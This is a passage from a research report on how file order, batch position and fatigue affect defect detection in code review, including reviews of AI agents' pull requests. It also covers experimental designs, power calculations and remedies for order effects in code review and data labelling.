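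Taking the maximum tends to give higher scores to pull requests that add more functions. If every new function had a 10% chance of closely matching an existing one, whoever wrote it, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of containing a close match (1 − 0.9⁵). This could explain part of the gap if agents add more functions at a time. The result also comes from a single project.

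Huang and colleagues then used a classifier to identify emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers suggest that AI-written code looks plausible, so reviewers become less vigilant and miss the redundancy.

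The data don't show that reviewers missed anything. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the most redundant pull requests received the friendliest comments, and a reviewer can point out a duplicate function politely. People may also be less inclined to get angry with a program than with a colleague.

Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a fuller argument for why it might matter that code looks tidy. People make mistakes for many reasons, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer may notice them, but a language model produces plausible-looking code even when it is wrong. A programmer who doesn't understand a system will usually fail when they try to change it, but a reviewer can approve a change that has passed its tests without realising that they don't understand it. The argument is credible, but it draws on general psychology and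 not on measurements of code review.

Duplicate functions are an unusual kind of delocalised defect because the original is often in a file that the pull request doesn't change. Reordering the changed files then can't put the two copies next to each other. The duplicate's position could still matter if seeing it late made the reviewer less likely to search the rest of the project.

### How long is the list?

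File order can only affect a review when a pull request changes more than one file, and agents have tended to change slightly fewer files than people. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 closed pull requests from five coding agents with 6,135 from people. The median agent pull request changed 3 files and 90 lines, while the median human one changed 4 files and 88 lines. The difference in lines was not significant. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents changed fewer files on average in every quarter studied.

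*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that other studies disagree about whether agents make larger or smaller changes. The agent data in Pham and Ghaleb's comparison also end in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. A developer who now gives an agent a day's work at once may get a much longer list of files.

Later pull requests changed 14.4% of the files that agents had added, compared with 3.4% of the files that people had added. Pham and Ghaleb point out that agents write more documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway, so the higher rate is not necessarily evidence that reviewers missed defects.

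The number of pull requests may matter more than the number of files in each. Agarwal and colleagues cite a count of over 400,000 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within two months of its release. A developer with ten small pull requests to review has a long batch even if each contains only three files. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, notes that little is known about how reviewers decide which AI-written pull requests deserve their effort. If developers open the easy or urgent ones first, comparing early and late reviews would mix the effect of position with the effect of that choice.

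### Who reviews the code?

File order can influence a person's verdict only if they look at the files. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews of GitHub pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The last two columns of this table cover projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and people.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
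|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews only from AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In shared projects, agents' pull requests were almost exactly as likely as people's to have a human reviewer. The low overall rate of human review for agents' work in the first column therefore seems to depend on which projects use agents. Some developers may also have read a change and merged it without leaving a review.

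In the shared projects, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on pull requests written by people. A count of comments by file position would be even harder to interpret for AI-written code, because many of the comments are instructions rather than assessments of the code.

Human review of agents' work has also become more common, at least by one measure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14%, the usual rate for people's pull requests, in early 2026. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the change, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work appears to get more or less independent review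 than people's depends on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a less encouraging trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, averaging about 29 reviews each (11,429 in total). Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests stayed about the same size, and approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects did not rise.

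This looks like session drift over a much longer period, and it may mean that reviewers grow careless. But they may have learned which tasks an agent does well, or the agents may have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by including the calendar date in its analysis. Approval still rose with experience for 65% of reviewers, but each reviewer's experience and the date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Neither study's approval figures show whether the approved code was faulty. Screening readers recalled fewer women later in a session without clearly missing more cancers, so a rise in approval doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers miss more faults.

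Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this habituation and their own finding that human review has become more common. Both could be true, since more pull requests may now get a human reviewer while each experienced reviewer approves a larger share of the ones they review.

Evidence on how much effort reviewers make is also mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code, which doesn't suggest that they approve it without scrutiny. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention, or an agent that needed instructions repeated.

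### Would the position effect be stronger or weaker?

Order effects may be stronger for AI-written code if AI increases the amount of code to review, makes that code look tidy or leaves defects that take more thought to find. They may be weaker if reviewers can choose their own order, automated checks remove simple defects before anyone reads the code, or early mistakes make reviewers more careful. Some of these possibilities have much stronger evidence than others.

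| Premise | Expected position effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes contain more files | Stronger | Mostly against, in data up to mid-2025 |
| Agents create longer queues of pull requests | Stronger | Good for the volume, none for the effect of place in the queue |
| Tidy code makes reviewers less careful | Stronger | Weak: friendlier comments and a plausible argument |
| The remaining defects need more understanding | Stronger | Moderate that people miss such errors more, none that position makes this worse |
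| Reviewers choose their own order | Weaker | Good, but equally true of human-written code |
| Automated checks remove simple defects | Weaker | Some, but the consequence is unclear |
| Early mistakes make reviewers more careful | Weaker | Mixed: a small effect with photographs, none with emissions figures |

Reviewers can choose their own order, but that is no reason to expect a smaller effect for AI-written code. Bouraffa and colleagues found that, even before coding agents were common, reviewers often departed from the alphabetical list, and the developers in the file-position experiment could also choose their own order.

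Automated checks could weaken or strengthen the effect of position. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which failing builds or tests were among the main reasons agents' pull requests were rejected, so checks do stop some faulty changes. That leaves fewer defects for reviewers to miss because of position. But if checks mainly remove the easy defects, those that remain will resemble the corner case more than the missing break. If the defect-type hypothesis is right, a late position would then cause reviewers to miss a larger share of them.

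Whether the effect counts as stronger also depends on how we measure it. Suppose that moving a defect from the first file to the last always divides the odds of finding it by 2.75, as it did for the corner-case bug. A defect that 82% of reviewers would find in the first file would be found by 62% in the last, and one that 31% would find in the first file would be found by 14% in the last. The harder defect has the smaller drop in percentage points (17 against 20), but it loses more than half of the reviewers who would have found it, while the easier one loses about a quarter. (The 82% and 31% are borrowed from the emissions experiment for illustration.)

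Early mistakes may make reviewers more careful, but only if a mistake appears early and the reviewer notices it. If an agent's change has one subtle bug, in the fifth file, the reviewer will get no warning from the first four. Better agents would make this more common, so experiments in which 40% or more of the AI's answers are wrong may overstate how alert reviewers remain.

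## How can a team measure order effects and reduce them?

A team that wants to know whether its reviewers miss more in later files might start with its own review history, which already exists and is often large. But the team can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content using this history, because when files are listed alphabetically, a file's position is related to the kind of code it contains. Fregnan and colleagues could adjust for whether a file was a test, but folder names may also correlate with how old the code is or how much other code relies on it.

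Comments are also a poor measure of defects found. Olewicki and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of review comments in five Microsoft projects led to no change in the code. They add that developers sometimes revise a file because of a comment on a different file or a conversation in person, and the log doesn't record the connection. Rahman and colleagues note that when a file has no comments, it may be correct, a reviewer may have read it without writing anything, or everyone may have overlooked it. In their data, files that later appeared in a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjusting for the size of the pull request. A manager who treated comments as a sign of thorough checking would therefore have had more confidence in files that were more likely to need a bug fix later.

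Old comments are also biased towards the order in which reviewers saw the files. Bagirov and colleagues checked how near the top of the list different orders would have put the files that received comments in IntelliJ IDEA reviews. Alphabetical order did slightly better than random order, although a file's alphabetical position has little to do with whether it contains defects. This is probably because reviewers had worked from an alphabetical list and commented more on the files at its top. Testing against old comments therefore puts any new order at a disadvantage.

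An easy improvement is to have the review tool reverse the file list for a random half of new pull requests. A file's position would then no longer depend only on its name, so the team could fairly compare how many comments the same kinds of file receive at the top and at the bottom. The team still couldn't count missed defects this way, because that requires knowing where the defects are.

### Planting defects

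Fregnan and colleagues swapped two defects between the first and last files and didn't tell reviewers that the study was about order. This design is a good starting point, and a team could make the results more informative by planting several defects of each type and rotating them through the middle positions too. The team should run pilot reviews to check that the defects are neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find, since position can't make much difference to a defect that everyone catches or everyone misses.

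The changes also need clean files in the same positions, so that the team can count false alarms. These may be rare, as 28 reviewers made only seven in total in an experiment described below. Including code that looks odd but is correct would produce more, and would show whether reviewers become more reluctant to report problems late in the list.

Planting bugs in live pull requests risks shipping them. Olewicki and colleagues avoided a similar problem by building a copy of their partner company's review tool and loading it with real changes that the participants had neither written nor reviewed. They paired developers who worked on the same parts of the code and gave both members of a pair the same two changes. One developer saw the first change's files in alphabetical order and the second change with its problem files at the top. The two orders were swapped for the partner. This prevents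 an unusually hard change, or practice from the first review, from favouring one order. They contacted 43 developers to get 29 participants, so a team should invite more people than it needs.

A team that mostly reviews AI-written code should use changes from the agent it works with and base the planted defects on mistakes that agent has made.

The tool should also record when people stop working. Four of the reviews in Olewicki and colleagues' experiment appeared to take more than an hour, but the logs had gaps of over 40 minutes with no activity. Assigning breaks at random would be more useful still, because without breaks, a file's place in the list and the time someone has been working rise together, and no analysis can separate their effects well. If a randomly chosen half of the reviewers pause for ten minutes after the third file and then catch more defects in the fifth than those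 who carried on, fatigue is probably part of the cause.

### A model of the results

A logistic regression can estimate the effects of position and defect type together:

ln(odds of finding the defect) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂T + β₃LT + u + v

L is 1 if the defect's file comes last and 0 if it comes first. T is 1 for a familiar pattern, such as a missing break, and 0 for a defect such as the corner case. The term u accounts for differences between reviewers, and v for differences between individual defects.

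The counts from the file-position experiment show how to read the coefficients. Without u and v, the model fitted to these counts has β₀ = 0.44, β₁ = −1.01, β₂ = −0.36 and β₃ = 0.64. For the corner case, coming last changes the log odds by β₁. This multiplies the odds by e^(−1.01) = 0.36, the 64% fall that Fregnan and colleagues report. For the missing break, the change is β₁ + β₃ = −0.37, so the interaction, β₃, is the difference between the two position effects. Fregnan and colleagues fitted a separate model for each defect, so they had no interaction term to test.

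The reviewer term keeps the model from counting ten reviews by one careful person as reviews by ten different people. Estimating the defect term requires several defects of each type.

Too few defects can make a study's estimates imprecise even if it has plenty of reviewers. Suppose the drop from first to last position varies among defects of the same type, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one defect of each type, the estimated difference between two types has a standard error of at least 14 points (10 × √2), however many reviewers take part. With eight of each, that minimum falls to 5 points. To reflect this uncertainty, the statistical model must also let the effect of position vary from one defect to another.

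A similar model can use the clean files to separate sensitivity from the decision threshold. The outcome becomes whether the reviewer flagged a file, and z, the conversion used in signal detection theory, replaces the log odds:

z(probability of a flag) = a + bF + cL + dFL

F is 1 for a faulty file and 0 for a clean one. Sensitivity is b for first files and b + d for last files, so d is the change in sensitivity. The threshold rises by −c. In the invented figures from the start of this report, the reviewer whose sensitivity fell has c = 0 and d = −0.84. The reviewer whose threshold rose has c = −0.56 and d close to 0. Both flagged 70 files late in the batch, but the model tells them apart. (The terms for reviewers and items belong in this model too.)

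### How many reviewers?

The number of reviewers needed in each group to compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Found when first | Found when last | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 36% | about 60 |
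| 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| 52% | 43% | about 480 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |

The top row shows the rates for the corner case, and the third row shows the rates for the missing break. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many reviewers, so a study that can detect a 25-point drop has little chance of detecting a 5-point one.

Fregnan and colleagues calculated before their experiment that 92 participants would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. That seems far too few. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to the difference between 60% and 50%, and the formula above gives about 385 people per group, or 770 in all, to detect it. With 106 people, the chance of detecting it is a little under one in five. Their calculation relied on a distribution for the predictor that the paper doesn't specify, which may explain why their figure is so much lower.

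If each reviewer sees one planted defect early and another late, 60 reviewers provide 60 early results and 60 late ones. That is enough to detect a 25-point effect averaged over both defects. Testing a single defect would take twice as many reviewers.

Testing whether position matters more for one type of defect takes many more reviewers. Suppose coming last lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points for corner cases and 12.5 for familiar patterns. The interaction is the difference between these drops, 12.5 points. An effect half as large as the corner-case drop takes four times as many reviewers to detect. The interaction also depends on four estimated percentages instead of two, which doubles that number. The study would need about 480 reviewers per group, eight times as many as for the corner case alone.

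If two groups review the same change with two defects swapped, the team also can't separate the interaction between defect type and position from a difference in skill between the groups. Most of this problem goes away if everyone reviews a second change with the defect types in the opposite positions, because each reviewer then sees both types in both positions.

Few teams have 60 reviewers, but 15 people could review four changes each, with one early and one late defect in every change. Shape of Code also recommends several reviews per person, so that the analysis can allow for people improving with practice. But reviewers may work out that the defects are planted and search harder than usual. Even if they don't, a study with 15 people can detect only a large effect. A team that can't run a bigger study may do better to choose an easy remedy based on general evidence than to rely on its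 own inconclusive test.

### Giving the second reviewer the opposite order

When two people review the same change, the second can read the files in reverse. Suppose each reviewer finds 61% of defects in the first file and 36% in the last, as with the corner case, and the two work independently. If both read file A first and file B last, the chance that both miss a defect is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.15, in A and 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, in B. If one reads in reverse, the chance that both miss a defect in either file is 0.39 × 0.64, or about 0.25.

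| | Defect in A caught | Defect in B caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers start with A | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| One starts with A, the other with B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average rises by only three percentage points. The main benefit is that detection is no longer weak in file B, though it gets worse in file A. The change is worthwhile if the defects in B are at least as serious as those in A. If A handles payments and B is a help page, the team might prefer both reviewers to start with A.

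The gain in the average is half the square of the difference between the two detection rates (0.25²/2 = 0.031), so it shrinks quickly when position matters less. With a drop of nine points, as for the missing break, the gain would be about 0.4 percentage points. This may partly explain why opposite reading orders made no detectable difference in the English mammography trial.

Real reviewers are not fully independent, since some bugs are hard for everyone. At the extreme, two reviewers who read a file in the same position would catch exactly the same bugs, so a second reviewer using the same order would add nothing and the detection rates would stay at 0.61 and 0.36. Reversing the second reviewer's order would bring both rates to 0.61, as long as moving a bug to the first file never makes it harder to find. So overlap between reviewers lowers the total number of bugs they catch but can make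 reversing the order more valuable. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's comments.

Giving each reviewer a separate random order has a similar but weaker effect, because two reviewers will sometimes get the same file last. For a single reviewer, a random order prevents the same kinds of file from always coming last, but it doesn't increase the average chance of finding a defect if every file is equally likely to contain one.

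### Keeping related files together

Shuffling files makes code review harder when it separates related code, a problem that doesn't arise when people label unrelated posts. In a random order, a reviewer may see a function in the second file and the code that calls it in the ninth. Some of the developers that Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they had written comments that turned out to be irrelevant once they reached a later file.

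A compromise is to shuffle groups of files. For example, a change might cover login, payments and email, with a source file and a test for each. The tool could keep each source file next to its test and shuffle the three pairs. That leaves six possible orders instead of 720, but every topic can still come first or last. A second reviewer could get the same pairs in reverse order. This seems sensible, but none of the experiments covered here has tested it.

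Grouping may help people understand a change even if it doesn't reduce the position effect. The evidence that it helps them find more defects is weak, because Baum and colleagues' comparisons of better and worse orders were inconclusive. Someone also has to decide which files belong together. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the author of a change could tell reviewers where to start, and a reader of Shape of Code's post already lists a suggested reading order at the top of large pull requests. The author is likely to know how the files fit together, but may direct reviewers away from code they wrongly think is safe. The same would apply to a coding agent that suggests an order for its own work.

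An unfamiliar order can confuse reviewers. Bouraffa and colleagues cite earlier research advising that tools explain any order they recommend, because an unexplained order can interrupt the reviewer's train of thought. They also suggest letting reviewers rearrange the list and showing the size of each change beside the file's name.

### Putting the riskiest files first

If reviewers read some file less carefully, it should be one that probably has no defects. Suppose file A has a 30% chance of containing a defect and file B a 10% chance, with the same detection rates as before. A reviewer catches about 22 defects per 100 pull requests when A comes first and B last (30 × 0.61 + 10 × 0.36), compared with about 17 when the order is reversed. The gain is the difference in risk multiplied by the difference in detection rates, so it disappears if the tool can't predict which file is riskier.

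The simplest guess is that the file with the most changed lines is the riskiest. Bagirov and colleagues tested sorting files by that measure, largest first, on reviews from 2020 to early 2023. These reviews averaged about 15 files, with comments on fewer than two. The researchers scored each review 1 if the first file with a comment was at the top of the list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. This table gives the average scores.

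| Files counted | Reviews | Alphabetical order | Largest change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commented files | 9,475 | 0.538 | 0.560 |
| Java files | 5,145 | 0.534 | 0.544 |
| Kotlin files | 4,075 | 0.448 | 0.538 |
| Files commented on only in a later round | 235 | 0.364 | 0.370 |

Putting the largest change first did slightly better overall, by a statistically significant 0.06 standard deviations. Kotlin, another programming language, was the exception, with a difference of 0.23. Bagirov and colleagues suggest the true benefit may be larger, because the reviewers had originally worked from an alphabetical list.

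There are also reasons to think the benefit is smaller. A file with more changed lines gives reviewers more to comment on, so it would tend to score well whether or not it had more serious defects. The bottom row is the most relevant to a team because it covers files that reviewers seem to have overlooked at first. The new order made almost no difference there, although 235 reviews are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Nobody reviewed code in the new order, so the study can't show whether people would have found more.

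Olewicki and colleagues had people review code with the known problem files first. Reviewers left 77 comments in 27 reviews, compared with 65 in 28 reviews in alphabetical order, a 23% increase in comments per review. Even if every comment were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in five. With the known problem files first, reviewers still commented on only 28% of them.

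A working tool would have to predict which files have problems. The models that Olewicki and colleagues trained put 9% to 50% more of these files near the top than alphabetical order did, so they would achieve only part of whatever benefit perfect predictions would bring. If a tool always put apparently safe files last, reviewers would also be more likely to miss problems in the files it wrongly judged safe.

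Some teams use another fixed rule, which is to list tests first. Spadini and colleagues found that with this order, reviewers catch more bugs in tests but fewer maintainability issues in production code.

### Splitting large changes

Splitting a change makes each list of files shorter. Di Biase and colleagues (2018) ran the best direct test of splitting in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They asked 28 professional developers and students to review about 100 lines of code in seven files of a Java game. The code gave one enemy a new behaviour and, as an unrelated change, reorganised a method that all the enemies used. Half of the participants got both changes in one pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each. The researchers had planted three bugs in the code.

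| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more bugs, but the experiment was too small to show whether splitting helps or hurts. If each group's 42 chances to find a bug are treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 14. One bug was also so hard that only one person found it.

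The fall in false alarms is more encouraging, though it is based on seven comments. The researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for even the first three rows. One false alarm came from a participant who wrongly thought that only one class used a method. It's not obvious why splitting the change would prevent that mistake.

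Di Biase and colleagues also didn't test whether splitting removes the position effect. Splitting may just move the effect, since someone still has to review one of the pull requests second. People with two pull requests took longer to find their second bug (a median of 375 seconds, against 222 for people with one), perhaps because they had to get used to a new topic, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

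Splitting by topic still seems better than splitting by length, because each part then makes sense without the others. Rahman and colleagues likewise advise against minimising the number of files if that would remove context reviewers need. Splitting probably helps most when different people can review the parts, so that the same pull request isn't always reviewed second.

### Checklists and progress markers

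A checklist might counter a position effect by giving the reviewer the same questions to ask of every file. The main checklist experiment covered here involved 67 professional Java developers, most of whom didn't often review code. Some had no guidance, some had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and others used a version that led them through the relevant items for each class and method.

Neither the plain checklist nor the guided version helped consistently. The plain checklist seemed to help with the hardest of the three changes, and the guided version with the smallest. But the developers found very few defects with or without help (on average 12.5% in the small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones), so the experiment had little chance of showing a clear benefit. The guided version also added about half an hour. The experiment didn't compare early files with late ones, so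 whether a checklist evens out attention remains untested.

A short checklist takes little effort, and it may be most useful for defects that people don't normally look for. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, one comment about an unchecked empty value made reviewers far more likely to find another such value. A checklist item might work the same way, and the reviewer could reread it when they reach the last file.

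Review tools can also show which files a reviewer has not inspected. Rahman and colleagues propose markers for files that someone has opened, commented on or marked as reviewed, and a warning when most of the comments are on a few files. These features should help when a reviewer skips a file, for example after an interruption. They would probably have helped little in the file-position experiment, where the last file was on screen for six minutes on average. The markers would have shown all five files as inspected even for most of the developers who missed the bug.

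A stronger version would require a separate verdict on each file before the reviewer can approve the change. Mammogram readers must record a decision for every woman, and they showed no clear loss of detection late in a session. But the two jobs differ in many other ways, and a hurried developer can approve each file without reading it. A team could test the rule by requiring separate verdicts in a random half of the reviews that contain planted defects.

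### Labels and preference pairs

Order effects are easier to deal with in labelling. The items are usually unrelated, so giving each labeller a separate random order takes almost no effort and doesn't make the work harder to understand. It also lets the team compare the labels a post receives when it appears early and when it appears late, which Beck and colleagues could not do with their fixed batches. Items that need context, such as the messages in a conversation, should stay together.

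For preference labels, the tool should randomly choose which response comes first and record the order. The team can then measure the position bias and add a position term to the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose the second response 52.5% of the time, about 3,140 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, assuming independent comparisons and no ties. A large labelling project could collect that many without a special experiment.

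Showing every pair in both orders balances the positions exactly. It's better to give the two orders to different people, because someone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first judgement. This doubles the number of labels if the team planned to collect one per pair, but adds none if it already planned to collect two. For most projects, randomizing the order within each pair is enough.

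Shorter batches help only if labellers return to their earlier standard at the start of each one. Beck and colleagues measured a fall of 4.4 percentage points in "offensive" labels over a batch of 50 tweets. If labellers do return to their earlier standard, cutting the batch to 25 tweets would reduce that fall to 2.2 points. If they go straight on to the next batch, the decline may continue. Shorter batches could also increase errors if a new person does each one, because people tend to be less accurate on their first few items. Giving each person a few practice items and discarding those labels would reduce that problem.

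Breaks are worth offering in long sessions, but the team should check how they affect judgements. After a rest, mammogram readers recalled more women, mostly without finding more cancers. Labellers might also flag more posts after a break without being more accurate. To find out, the team can mix in some posts with agreed labels and compare correct flags and false alarms before and after the break. A rule to stop after 60 minutes can't help with the last of five files in a half-hour code review.
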